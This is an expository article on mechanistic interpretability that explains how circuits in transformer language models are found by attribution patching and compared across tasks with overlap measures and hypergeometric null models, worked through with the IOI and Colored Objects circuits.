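# Null models and overlap statistics for circuit components shared across tasks

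## Circuits, attribution scores and the claim that two tasks share components

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal computation, often by looking for circuits. A circuit is the small part of a network that produces its behaviour on one task, such as finishing a sentence with the right name. When the circuits for two tasks contain the same parts, researchers often infer that the network reuses one mechanism for both. The strength of that inference depends on how much overlap to expect anyway. Two circuits in one network can share parts by chance, and they will share more if a few parts matter for almost everything the network does. A null model is a rule for generating comparison circuits that lack the sharing under test, which provides a baseline for judging the observed overlap.

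### The network as a graph

Most circuit research concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. The network converts the last token's final vector into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token.

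Each layer contains two kinds of component, attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. An attention head moves information between tokens. For each token, it assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, combines information from them in proportion to those weights, and adds the result to the current token's vector. A head "attends" to a token when it gives that token a large weight. The MLP block passes each token's vector separately through thousands of simple units called neurons. GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019, is a common test subject. Its smallest version, GPT-2 Small, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers with 16 heads each, or 384 heads in all.

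Each component adds its output to the residual stream, which at any point is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as a communication channel. Because the outputs are added together, any later component can take in the output of any earlier one, however many layers lie between them. Researchers can therefore draw the network as a graph in which the components are nodes and an edge runs from each component to every later one. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports 32,491 edges for GPT-2 Small.

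A circuit is then a subset of the nodes or of the edges. The researcher chooses how finely to divide the model, and this choice greatly changes the number of components. The models in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) have between 234 and 1,188 components if one counts heads and whole MLP blocks, and between 229,376 and 350,208 if one counts the neurons inside the MLP blocks.

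### Scoring components and edges

Activation patching is the basic tool for finding out which components matter. It needs two slightly different prompts that call for different answers. Hanna and colleagues give the example of "The keys on the cabinet", which should continue with "are", and a corrupted version, "The key on the cabinet", which should continue with "is". The researcher runs the network on the corrupted prompt and stores the output of every component, then runs it on the clean prompt, but swaps in the stored output of one component and lets everything downstream recompute. The effect is usually measured with the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer (here "are") minus the logit of the wrong one. If the logit difference falls sharply, that component carried information about whether the subject was singular or plural, and if it barely changes, the component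 did little for this contrast.

One could also set the component's output to zero. But zero may lie far outside the values that the component normally produces, and the network may then fail for reasons unrelated to the task. Using a stored output from a similar, corrupted prompt avoids this problem, but the corrupted prompt then helps to define the task. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that if the corrupted prompt replaces a name with a random name, the experiment tests the choice between the right name and a random one, which is a narrower task than producing the right name.

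Patching every edge takes one run of the network per edge for each pair of prompts. Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces all those runs with an estimate from calculus. For an edge from component u to component v, the attribution score is

score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL(s)

Here zᵤ is the output of u on the clean prompt s, and z′ᵤ is its output on the corrupted prompt. L is a loss, usually the task measure with its sign reversed, and ∇ᵥL(s) is the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as the input to v changes. The product estimates how much the loss would rise if the edge carried the corrupted signal instead of the clean one. Computing the scores of all edges takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

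The estimate is rough. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), an early test of the method, found only a weak relation between the estimated effects and those from real patching (R² = 0.27). The estimate can be off because the gradient gives only the slope at the clean prompt, while the true response may curve on the way to the corrupted one. In the worst case, the response is flat at the clean prompt, and an important edge gets a score near zero.

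Hanna and colleagues therefore introduced a version with integrated gradients, EAP-IG. It takes the gradient at m points along the straight line between the two prompts, with each prompt in the form of its token vectors, and averages them:

score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥL(s′ + (k/m)(s − s′)), for k = 1, …, m

They used m = 5. In their tests on GPT-2 Small, the EAP-IG scores correlated above 0.8 with the real patching effects, and EAP always did worse. Mueller and colleagues later compared a range of circuit-finding methods across several models, and EAP-IG performed best on average. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) counts it among the usual methods. Like patching, EAP-IG scores each edge separately, but the effect of removing many edges together need not equal the sum of their separate effects.

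### From scores to a circuit

Researchers commonly rank edges by absolute score, because some components push against the right answer but are still part of how the network handles the task. A discovery threshold then turns the ranking into a circuit. Some researchers keep every edge whose score exceeds a fixed value, some keep a fixed number of top edges, and others add edges until the circuit reproduces enough of the network's behaviour.

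That last rule needs a measure of "enough", which is faithfulness. The researcher runs the network on clean prompts but feeds corrupted signals through every edge outside the circuit. Let m_C be the task measure in that run, m the measure for the intact network on clean prompts, and m_∅ the measure when everything is corrupted. Then

faithfulness = (m_C − m_∅) / (m − m_∅)

Suppose the intact network has a logit difference of 4, the fully corrupted network has −1, and the circuit reaches 3.25. The circuit's faithfulness is (3.25 − (−1)) / (4 − (−1)) = 4.25 / 5 = 0.85. A faithfulness of 0 means the circuit recovers none of the gap between the corrupted and intact networks, and 1 means it matches the intact network. The value can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that reduce the logit difference.

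Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) studied ten language tasks in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* For each task, they took the smallest set of top-scoring edges that reached 85% faithfulness. They stopped there because faithfulness rises quickly at first, then slowly approaches 100% as many minor edges are added. The cut-off is reasonable, but a different one would put different components into the circuit.

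A high score does not show that a circuit is the only faithful one for its task, because a network can have backup components. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) disabled all the heads that normally copied the answer into the output. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying.

### Indirect object identification and Colored Objects

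The task in that study was indirect object identification (IOI). The network reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour in GPT-2 Small to 26 attention heads in seven classes. The circuit has three main steps. First, some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. Their output feeds inhibition heads, which steer later heads away from the repeated name. Those later heads, called name movers, then attend to the other name and raise its logit. With everything outside the circuit switched off, the network kept 87% of its logit difference.

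This was an impressive explanation of one sentence pattern. The obvious objection was that if the network handles every task in its own way, a full collection of circuits would be no easier to understand than the network itself. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) addressed this objection and turned component sharing into a quantitative research claim.

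Merullo and colleagues compared IOI with a task called Colored Objects. A typical IOI prompt in their data begins "Then, Matthew and Robert had a lot of fun at the school" and continues "Robert gave a ring to", and the right answer is "Matthew". A Colored Objects prompt describes a table with "a blue pencil, a black necklace, and a yellow lighter" and asks "What color is the pencil?" A solved example of the same form comes first, to give the network a pattern to follow. The two tasks use very different language, but both require picking one item from a short list in the text. Merullo and colleagues chose Colored Objects because they had already noticed this resemblance, so the pair is not a random sample of the tasks a language model can do.

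GPT-2 Small was too weak at Colored Objects, so the study used GPT-2 Medium and first reproduced the IOI circuit there. On IOI, GPT-2 Medium always scored the correct name above the other name. On Colored Objects, it always answered with one of the three colours on the table, but chose the correct one only 49.6% of the time.

To find the heads they used path patching, a refinement of activation patching that Wang and colleagues had introduced. Ordinary patching shows that a head matters without showing which later components it acts through. Path patching takes a sender, such as one head, and a set of receivers, such as the logits or a group of later heads. The procedure has four runs:

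1. Run the network on prompt A and store all activations.
2. Do the same for prompt B.
3. Run the network on B with the sender's output from A. Hold the later heads at their stored values, except for the receivers, which recompute.
4. Run the network on B once more with the receivers' new values, and measure the change in the logit difference.

MLP blocks recompute throughout, so only attention heads could enter the two circuits.

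Merullo and colleagues worked backwards from the output and found that, on both tasks, the heads with the largest direct effect on the logits were mover heads. They then looked for heads that influence the movers' queries, the vectors that determine where a head attends. These differed between the tasks: they were inhibition heads on IOI and "content gatherer" heads on Colored Objects, which attend to the object in the question and pass on which object it is. When the researchers blocked the content gatherer heads from attending to the words of the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about what random guessing among three colours would give. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads from those layers left it at 49.9%. One stage further back, both tasks again relied on largely the same heads, which detect that a word has occurred before.

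For the comparison they kept the top 2% of heads at each patching stage and reported that the tasks share 25 of 32 heads, or 78%. Four of the remaining heads belong only to IOI (three inhibition heads and one negative mover, which lowers the logit of whatever it attends to), and three content gatherers belong only to Colored Objects. Since 25 + 4 + 3 = 32, the denominator is the number of heads that appear in either circuit, and the figure is an intersection over union. The IOI circuit therefore has 29 heads and the Colored Objects circuit 28, sizes that the paper does not state. The stated threshold does not quite fit these counts. Two per cent of 384 heads is about eight, so three stages could supply at most 24 heads per task, fewer than the 25 shared ones. Either the actual selection was looser than the rule or it drew on more than three patching runs.

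Besides counting shared heads, Merullo and colleagues intervened on the heads missing from the Colored Objects circuit. These heads were active on that task but had little useful effect. The three inhibition heads (12.3, 13.4 and 13.13, where 12.3 means head 3 of layer 12) spread their attention over all the colour words, both correct and incorrect, and the negative mover (19.1) mostly attended to the first token of the prompt. To test what would happen if these heads behaved as they do on IOI, the researchers forced each to split its attention evenly between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. Changing only the inhibition heads raised it to 81.5%, and changing only the negative mover raised it to 78.1%.

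The researchers had to know the right answer to direct attention to the wrong ones, so the rise in accuracy does not show that the network can solve the task this way unaided. The negative mover also acts directly on the logits, so its share of the gain is little evidence about the rest of the circuit. The mover heads, which are downstream of the inhibition heads, provide better evidence. They attended less to the wrong colours, and their contribution to the right answer grew about threefold, as expected from the IOI circuit. This shows a causal link between particular heads that holds on both tasks, which a count of shared heads could not have shown.

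The 78% was nevertheless the easiest result to repeat with other tasks and models. Merullo and colleagues presented the work as a spotlight poster at ICLR 2024. Later studies, such as *Circuit Compositions* by Mondorf, Wold and Plank, examined how the circuits of related tasks fit together.

Merullo and colleagues compared the 78% overlap between the IOI and Colored Objects circuits with the overlap for two other tasks, Greater-Than and World Capitals. In Greater-Than, the network must finish a phrase such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Of the 18 components in that circuit, 4 also appear in the Colored Objects circuit (22%) and 3 in the IOI circuit (17%). In World Capitals, the network must name the capital of a country, and 4 of the 16 components appear in both of the original circuits (25%). These figures are much lower than 78%, but they are not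 directly comparable with it, because the denominator is now the size of the new circuit and the new circuits include MLP blocks, which the original search could not select.

The ten heads with the strongest direct effect on the logits in IOI and the ten in Colored Objects had five heads in common in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Yet five of the ten IOI heads in GPT-2 XL had the same kind of function on both tasks, four as movers and one as a negative mover. Merullo and colleagues described measuring overlap as an open problem.

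Random draws of 29 and 28 heads from 384 would have far fewer than 25 in common. But Li and Subramani found that circuits of heads and MLP blocks share most of their components across tasks, whether or not the tasks are related. An overlap of 78% may therefore not be high compared with the overlap between circuits for unrelated tasks.

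## Measures of overlap between two circuits

The 78% overlap between the IOI and Colored Objects circuits is the intersection divided by the union, whereas the 17% to 25% overlap for Greater-Than and World Capitals is the intersection divided by the size of the new circuit alone. Calculated as intersection over union, the lower figures would have been 7% to 10%. Both ranges are well below 78%, but overlap percentages are hard to interpret without knowing the formula used.

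### Counting shared components

Let a be the number of components in the smaller circuit, b the number in the larger one, and t the number they share. The table shows the common overlap measures for a circuit of 20 heads and a circuit of 60 heads that share 15. Together, the two circuits contain 20 + 60 − 15 = 65 different heads.

| Measure | Formula | Question it answers | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
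| Intersection over union (IoU, Jaccard index) | t / (a + b − t) | What share of all the heads in either circuit is in both? | 15/65 = 0.23 |
| Dice coefficient | 2t / (a + b) | How large is the shared part compared with the average circuit? | 30/80 = 0.38 |
| Intersection over minimum (IoM) | t / a | How much of the smaller circuit lies inside the larger? | 15/20 = 0.75 |
| Recall of the smaller circuit by the larger | t / a | How much of the smaller circuit does the larger contain? | 15/20 = 0.75 |
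| Recall of the larger circuit by the smaller | t / b | How much of the larger circuit does the smaller contain? | 15/60 = 0.25 |
| Shared fraction of two top-k lists | (heads in both lists) / k | What share of one task's k highest-scoring heads is also in the other task's top k? | 0 to 0.75 for k = 20 |

The same two circuits therefore overlap by 23% or by 75%, depending on the measure. IoU and Dice always rank pairs of circuits in the same order, because Dice = 2 · IoU / (1 + IoU). Recall depends on which circuit is the reference, so it suits a hypothesis about containment, such as that the circuit for a complex task includes the circuit for a simpler one. IoM is the larger of the two recalls.

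The shared fraction requires lists of equal length, so it can't be calculated from the example's counts alone. If a researcher cuts the 60-head circuit down to its 20 highest-scoring heads, anywhere from none to all of the 15 shared heads might remain. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), which compares the heads behind sycophancy and lying, sets k, the length of each list, to the square root of the number of heads in the model, rounded up. This gives 12 for GPT-2 Small and 20 for GPT-2 Medium. Larger models have longer lists, which would tend to raise the count of shared heads, so the paper also reports the count divided by k.

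When two circuits have the same size s, IoM, Dice and both recalls all equal t/s, while IoU is t/(2s − t). IoU is then the strictest of the measures. Two circuits that share half their components have an IoU of one third, and they must share two thirds to reach an IoU of 0.5.

A fixed list length also requires a rule for ties. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compared two versions of a transformer that predicts the next step of a formal proof. One was an ordinary model, and the other was trained with 75% of its weights held at zero. They scored each head by the number of selected connections that run through it and compared the top ten heads of the two versions. Many heads had equal scores. When they broke the ties by the heads' order in the model, the mean IoU was 0.67, which corresponds to eight shared heads out of ten. When they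 broke the ties at random, it fell to 0.03 with the same circuits and scores, so the high figure came almost entirely from a default in the sorting. Sheng and Fu recommend reporting the tie-breaking rule along with the extraction rule and the type of graph.

### Circuits of unequal size

IoU cannot exceed the ratio of the smaller circuit to the larger. The circuits cannot share more components than the smaller one has, so t ≤ a. Their union contains the whole larger circuit, so a + b − t ≥ b. Dividing gives

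IoU = t / (a + b − t) ≤ a / b

IoU reaches its maximum, a/b, only when the smaller circuit lies entirely inside the larger. In the example the maximum is 20/60 = 0.33, so an IoU of 0.23 is much closer to it than it looks. IoM can reach 1 whatever the sizes. If m is the IoM and r the ratio a/b, then IoU = mr / (1 + r − mr), so for a given nonzero IoM, the IoU falls as the sizes move apart.

Such differences in size are common when researchers add edges until each circuit is faithful enough. In the 2025 study of ten language tasks by Hanna and colleagues, the circuit for subject-verb agreement contained on average 0.71% of a model's edges and the circuit for Colored Objects 3.00%. Two circuits of those sizes can have an IoU of at most about 0.24. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) builds some circuits from the top 2.5% or 5% of edges. At each percentage, all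 circuits within a model have the same size, so the maximum IoU is 1. Its other circuits, the smallest with a faithfulness above 0.85, can differ in size, which lowers the maximum.

*The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) studies how four small language models detect an error in a worked addition problem. The error is either in the equation ("5 + 8 = 16") or in the final answer, where a correct sum of 13 is followed by "Thus, Jane has 16 apples". In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the circuit for equation errors has 245 edges and the circuit for answer errors has 53. They share 49 edges, and their union has 249. The IoM is therefore 49/53 = 0.92, while the IoU is 49/249 = 0.20, just below the ceiling of 53/245 = 0.22 for circuits of these sizes.

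The two measures can also rank models differently. In Llama-3.2-3B, where the circuits are closer in size, the IoU is 0.59 and the IoM is 0.75. Llama's two circuits are much more alike than Qwen's by IoU but less alike by IoM. Bertolazzi and colleagues attribute the spread in IoU mainly to circuit size. For Phi-3-Mini they report an IoU of 0.80, but their counts of 235 shared edges and 340 in the union give 0.69.

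Qwen's 49 shared edges, run alone as a circuit, recovered about 79% of the model's logit difference on equation errors and 83% on answer errors. In a mathematical version of the same model, the IoM was almost identical (0.91), but the 20 shared edges recovered only 47% on each task. A high IoM shows that one circuit lies mostly inside the other, but the shared part may still be too small to do the task.

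Recall favors larger circuits, the opposite of IoU's bias. The recall of circuit B by circuit A is the fraction of B's components that A also contains. Adding components to A never lowers this recall, because the number of shared components cannot fall and the denominator, the size of B, does not change. Recall reaches 1 when A is the whole network. IoU, by contrast, falls whenever the added component is outside B. Hanna and colleagues found that circuit size dominated their recall figures, with large circuits containing much of the other circuits, which contained little of the large ones.

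### Overlap among string-editing circuits

Mondorf and colleagues reported both IoU and IoM for tasks with known relations. They trained a transformer of 58 million parameters on ten string-editing operations, such as copying a string, reversing it, or swapping its first and last symbols. For each operation, they then trained a mask that keeps as few activations as possible while preserving the network's output. Each activation is a single number in the output of an attention or MLP module, a much finer unit than a whole head. The copy circuit was the smallest, and the largest, for placing the second of two strings before the first, kept 39% of the activations.

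Most pairs of circuits had an IoU between 0.20 and 0.30. The circuits for reverse, swap and shift (which moves the first symbol to the end) had IoUs of 0.36 to 0.42 and IoMs of around 0.60. Two circuits of equal size with an IoM of 0.60 would have an IoU of 0.43, so these three must be fairly similar in size, and the ceiling that unequal sizes put on IoU hardly affects their figures. The copy circuit lies largely inside the others, which is easier to see from IoM than from IoU.

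The higher overlap makes sense, since all three operations rearrange a string. But the three circuits were poor at each other's tasks. The reverse circuit solved 1% of swap problems, and the swap circuit solved 27% of reverse problems. By contrast, the circuit for repeating a string twice solved 90% of copy problems. Random variation in training the masks probably doesn't explain the pattern, because five runs with different random seeds gave identical circuits for the operation reported as an example. The method of disabling activations mattered more, since replacing them with zero instead of their average value selected noticeably different circuits, especially for operations on a single string.

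### Heads, neurons, edges and token positions

All these formulas count units, and the researcher decides what a unit is. Including MLP blocks as well as attention heads can raise the overlap considerably. Suppose two circuits in GPT-2 Small have 20 heads each and share 5, for an IoU of 5/35 = 0.14. If both also contain all 12 MLP blocks, the IoU rises to 17/47 = 0.36, although they share no additional heads. This example is realistic, since Hanna and colleagues found every MLP block in every circuit of their main analysis.

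In some models, two circuits almost have to overlap heavily because they consist mostly of MLP blocks and the model has few of them. The EAP-IG circuits that Li and Subramani found in two Gemma 2 models were more than 93% MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads but only 26 MLP blocks, so a circuit with 10% of the model's components has 23. If two such circuits each contain 22 MLP blocks and one head, they must share at least 18 blocks. Their IoU is then at least 18/28 = 0.64, whatever the tasks.

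Across six tasks and five models, Li and Subramani found a mean IoU of 0.56 between the EAP-IG circuits of different tasks when they counted heads and MLP blocks. When they counted the neurons inside the MLP blocks, the IoU was near zero for every pair except ARC Easy and ARC Challenge, which come from the same benchmark. Two tasks can evidently use different neurons in the same MLP block. But neuron circuits also varied widely within a single task. In the median case, 3.9% of the neurons selected for one example belonged to the circuit for the whole task, compared with 88.6% of the heads and MLP blocks. Unstable neuron selection may therefore explain part of the low overlap between tasks.

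Neuron overlaps also depend on the length of the lists. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model, and averages the IoU of each pair of tasks over the models that have both. One of its diagrams rescales the overlaps so that every task's total is 1. This makes the diagram easier to read, but it no longer shows that some tasks overlap more overall than others.

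Edges represent the flow of information between components, so two circuits can contain the same nodes but share no edges. For example, if one circuit has the edges w → y and x → z, and another has w → z and x → y, their node IoU is 1 and their edge IoU is 0. The same can happen in a large network such as GPT-2 Small, which has 32,491 edges but only 158 nodes, including the input and the output. A circuit with a few per cent of the edges can include most of the nodes, and another circuit can include the same nodes through different edges.

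Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found one circuit for IOI in GPT-2 and then searched for another with a penalty on reusing the first one's edges. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared 96, an edge IoU of 4.1%, yet both solved the task perfectly. Their node IoU was 64.2%. The gap is partly due to the search, which penalized only shared edges, but the result shows that two circuits for the same task can have a node IoU above 60% and almost entirely different edges.

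Edge IoU is usually lower than node IoU, but it can be higher. Suppose two circuits share four nodes and all six edges between them, and each circuit also has three nodes of its own, each attached by one edge. The node IoU is 4/10 = 0.40 and the edge IoU is 6/12 = 0.50.

Comparing edges can also show where in the model two circuits overlap. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of models that grade text, computes a separate IoU for each pairing of an edge's start layer and end layer. Circuits for tasks with the same answer format shared extra edges, mostly in the middle and late layers.

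The finest division of edges counts each edge separately at every token position. Bertolazzi and colleagues used this division in the arithmetic study, counting an edge as shared only if both circuits use it at the same place in the prompt. Their eight prompt templates put the numbers in different places, so they gave the positions common labels, such as "first digit of the result", before comparing circuits. If one circuit uses an edge only at the equation and another uses it only at the final answer, the per-position IoU for that edge is 0, but the ordinary edge IoU is 1. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points out that most circuit discovery cannot detect this difference because it makes a single decision per edge for the whole prompt. The paper also scored each edge at each position and found that, for edges shared by two circuits, the distribution of scores over the prompt was slightly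 more similar when the circuits came from the same group of inputs.

### Measures that need no cutoff

A circuit includes a component that scores just above the threshold and omits one that scores just below it, even if their scores are nearly equal. Several measures avoid this problem by comparing the attribution scores directly.

Spearman correlation ranks all n components by score on each task and compares the ranks. Without ties, and with dᵢ as the difference between component i's two ranks, it is

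ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Spearman correlation gives the bottom of the ranking as much weight as the top. Most components have scores near zero on any given task, and noise largely determines their order, which can hide strong agreement at the top. *DifFRACT* (2026), a study of circuits in image-generating diffusion models, found the same effect when comparing predicted influences with measured ones. In the part of the model that processes text, the median Pearson correlation, which uses the values themselves rather than their ranks, was 0.76, but the Spearman correlation was 0.56. The strong influences lined up well, but the weak ones were in almost arbitrary order.

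Rank-biased overlap gives more weight to the top of the list. Let A_d be the shared fraction of the two top-d lists. Then

RBO = (1 − p) Σ p^(d−1) A_d, for d = 1, 2, 3, …

The researcher chooses p between 0 and 1, and a smaller p concentrates the weight nearer the top. At p = 0.9, the ten comparisons from the top 1 through the top 10 carry 65% of the weight. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) uses RBO alongside Spearman correlation to compare methods that score training examples, and RBO applies to components in the same way. If two tasks in GPT-2 Medium had the same five top heads in the same order and the other 379 heads in unrelated orders, RBO at p = 0.9 would be about 0.68 and the Spearman correlation about 0.04. RBO still depends on the choice of p, which reduces the weight of lower ranks gradually, whereas a cutoff excludes every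 rank below it.

Score-weighted Jaccard and cosine similarity use the sizes of the scores. With xᵢ and yᵢ as the scores of component i on the two tasks,

weighted Jaccard = Σ min(xᵢ, yᵢ) / Σ max(xᵢ, yᵢ)

cosine = Σ xᵢyᵢ / √(Σ xᵢ² · Σ yᵢ²)

Weighted Jaccard needs non-negative scores, so researchers must take absolute values. They must also put the two tasks' scores on a common scale, for example by making each task's scores sum to 1, because one task may measure differences in logits and the other differences in probability. If every score is 0 or 1 and left unscaled, the formula reduces to ordinary IoU. Cosine similarity does not depend on scale and can keep the signs, so a component that supports the right answer on one task and works against it on the other can count as disagreement. With absolute values, it would count as agreement.

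Cosine similarity is very sensitive to a few large scores, because it multiplies the two tasks' scores for each component. Suppose both tasks give one shared component a score of 10, and each task also has 20 components of its own with a score of 1. The cosine is 100/120 = 0.83, the weighted Jaccard is 10/50 = 0.20, and the IoU is 1/41 = 0.02. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the cosine between edge scores from different groups of inputs was between 0.95 and 0.99, which makes the comparisons hard to tell apart.

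In pilot tests for their 2025 study, Hanna and colleagues tried two weighted measures, cosine similarity and a weighted edit distance, which adds up the differences between the two tasks' scores for each edge. Each measure gave very similar values for all the circuits. The researchers think this is probably because EAP and EAP-IG rank edges better than they estimate the size of each edge's effect. If so, a measure based on size mostly compares estimation errors, while IoU requires only that the right edges rank at the top. Another possibility is that a few edges had very large scores on every task, which would also make the values alike. Hanna and colleagues did not test these explanations against each other. They still consider weighted measures closer to the ideal if the estimates improve. One they suggest is weighted recall, in which each edge of the reference circuit counts in proportion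 to its score.

### Three or more circuits

IoU extends naturally to a group of circuits as the number of components in all of them divided by the number in at least one. Adding a circuit cannot increase the first number or decrease the second, so the group IoU never rises as the group grows, and a value for three tasks is not comparable with one for ten. Chen and colleagues observed this pattern with 20 circuits for IOI, although their penalty on overlap also tended to lower the IoU. The pairwise overlaps do not determine the group IoU. If three circuits consist of heads 1 and 2, heads 2 and 3, and heads 1 and 3, every pair shares a head but no head is in all three.

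Which components are in the common core can be more informative than how many there are. In Llama-3.2-3B, Li and Subramani found 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads that were in the circuits of all six tasks. One head sent 7.9 times as much attention to the start-of-text token as to the prompt. The other two attended to task-relevant tokens whatever the task. Li and Subramani take this as preliminary evidence that the core is general-purpose, but they did not analyse the MLP blocks.

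A strict intersection excludes any component that is missing from even one circuit, though it may be missing only because of noise. Bertolazzi and colleagues therefore used a "soft intersection", which keeps each edge that appears in at least a chosen share of the circuits. They found one circuit for each of their eight prompt templates, so a threshold of 1/8 gives the union and 8/8 gives the strict intersection. For Qwen-2.5-1.5B they chose 5/8 for equation errors and 8/8 for answer errors because these thresholds gave the best balance of size and faithfulness. The stricter threshold helped make the answer-error circuit small, so the IoU of 0.20 between the two circuits partly reflects the choice of thresholds.

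## The overlap expected when components are chosen at random

If two randomly chosen circuits each contain a third of a network's components, their IoU will be about 0.20 on average. If each contains 1% of the components, the average is about 0.005. An observed IoU of 0.20 would therefore be unremarkable for the larger circuits but very surprising for the smaller ones. The simplest way to tell such cases apart is the uniform null, in which every component has the same chance of entering a circuit and the circuits for different tasks are chosen independently. This null model preserves only the sizes of the real circuits.

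### The hypergeometric distribution

Let N be the number of units in the network, which may be heads, neurons or edges. As before, a and b are the sizes of the two circuits and t is the number of units they share. Hold the first circuit fixed and draw the b units of the second at random, without replacement. This is the textbook problem of drawing b balls from an urn of N balls, a of which are black, and counting the black ones. The count follows the hypergeometric distribution:

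P(t) = C(a, t) · C(N − a, b − t) / C(N, b)

C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things from n. The denominator is the number of possible second circuits. The numerator is the number of those that share exactly t units with the first circuit, which equals the number of ways to choose t units from inside the first circuit times the number of ways to choose the other b − t from outside it. Holding the second circuit fixed instead gives the same result.

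The mean follows from a short argument. Each unit of the second circuit has probability a/N of lying in the first, and there are b such units, so

expected overlap = ab/N

The variance is

variance = (ab/N) · (1 − a/N) · (1 − b/N) · N/(N − 1)

When both circuits are small compared with the network, the last three factors are close to 1, so the variance is close to the mean. For example, if the expected overlap is four edges, the standard deviation is about two.

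The p-value for an observed overlap of t units is the sum of P(t), P(t + 1) and so on up to P(a), where a is the size of the smaller circuit. This tail probability is the chance that random circuits of the same sizes would share at least as many units as the real ones. Hanna and colleagues use this calculation for both edges and nodes in their study of ten language tasks.

### Expected IoU

Dividing the expected overlap by the size of the union gives the approximate IoU of two random circuits:

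expected IoU ≈ (ab/N) / (a + b − ab/N)

If both circuits have k units, this simplifies to

expected IoU ≈ k / (2N − k)

GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges. Two circuits of 200 edges each, chosen at random, would share 200²/32,491 = 1.23 edges on average, and their IoU would be about 200/(64,982 − 200) = 0.0031.

The formula is approximate because the average of a ratio differs from the ratio of the averages. IoU rises faster than in proportion to t, since each additional shared unit also shrinks the union, so the true mean is slightly higher than the formula gives. For the 200-edge circuits the difference is about 0.25%, which is too small to matter.

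If each circuit contains a fraction p = k/N of the network, the expected IoU is p/(2 − p). A larger network with the same p makes the IoU of random circuits less variable but leaves its average almost unchanged. This helps when comparing node circuits with edge circuits. In the study by Hanna and colleagues, node circuits contained about 25% of the model on average, which gives an expected IoU of 0.25/1.75 = 0.14. Their edge circuits contained at most a few per cent of the edges, and two random circuits with 3% each have an expected IoU of 0.015. An IoU of 0.14 would thus be no more than chance for typical node circuits but about nine times the chance level for edge circuits of that size.

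Intersection over minimum (IoM) has a simpler chance value. The expected overlap is ab/N, and dividing by the smaller size a gives b/N, the fraction of the network in the larger circuit. A circuit that contains half the network's components will, on average, contain half of any randomly chosen circuit, so a high IoM is weak evidence when one circuit is very large.

### The IOI and Colored Objects circuits

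Merullo and colleagues reported 25 shared heads between the IOI and Colored Objects circuits in GPT-2 Medium. The circuits have 29 and 28 heads, and the model has 384. Only heads could enter these circuits, so N = 384 is the right total. Under the uniform null:

- The expected overlap is 29 × 28 / 384 = 2.11 heads.
- The standard deviation is 1.35 heads.
- The expected IoU is about 2.11/(57 − 2.11) = 0.04, compared with the observed 0.78.
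- The observed overlap is 17 standard deviations above the mean.
- The chance of sharing 25 or more heads is about 6 × 10⁻³².

Two randomly chosen circuits of this size would share five or fewer heads about 99% of the time, so random selection is unlikely to explain the overlap between these two circuits.

The conclusion doesn't depend much on the total of 384, which may be too high because many heads may do nothing useful on any task of this kind. If only 100 heads were real candidates, random circuits would share about eight, and 25 would still be eight standard deviations above the mean. The expected overlap reaches 25 only when the pool shrinks to about 32 heads, which is the number of distinct heads in the two circuits combined.

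### P-values and the amount of sharing

Rejecting the uniform null can mean little, because even overlaps meant to illustrate dissimilar circuits can be statistically significant by the usual standards. This is true of the other two tasks that Merullo and colleagues examined. They presented Greater-Than as an example of very low overlap. Its circuit has nine attention heads (the other nine components are MLP blocks), and four of these heads also belong to the Colored Objects circuit. Nine random heads would include 0.66 of that circuit's heads on average, and the chance of four or more is about 0.002. For World Capitals, four of seven heads also belong to the IOI circuit, and the corresponding probability is below 0.001.

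A p-value combines the strength of the association between two circuits with the number of units in the network. To separate the two, give each unit a 1 if it is in a circuit and a 0 if it is not. Let φ be the Pearson correlation between the two circuits' lists of ones and zeros, which works out as

φ = (tN − ab) / √(ab(N − a)(N − b))

If membership in two circuits has correlation φ across N components, the observed overlap lies φ · √(N − 1) standard deviations above its mean under random selection. For a correlation of 0.1, this is about 2 standard deviations among 384 heads and 18 among 32,491 edges. The association between the circuits is equally weak in both cases, but a researcher who counts edges will report a much more statistically significant result.

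Suppose two circuits in GPT-2 Small each contain 3% of the edges, or 975, and share 60. Random circuits of the same size would share about 29 on average. The p-value is below one in a million, even though 94% of each circuit's edges are absent from the other and the IoU is only 0.03. In very small networks, a large overlap can easily arise by chance. If two circuits of three heads in a 12-head network share two heads, their IoU is 0.5, but the probability of at least that much overlap is 28/220, or 0.13.

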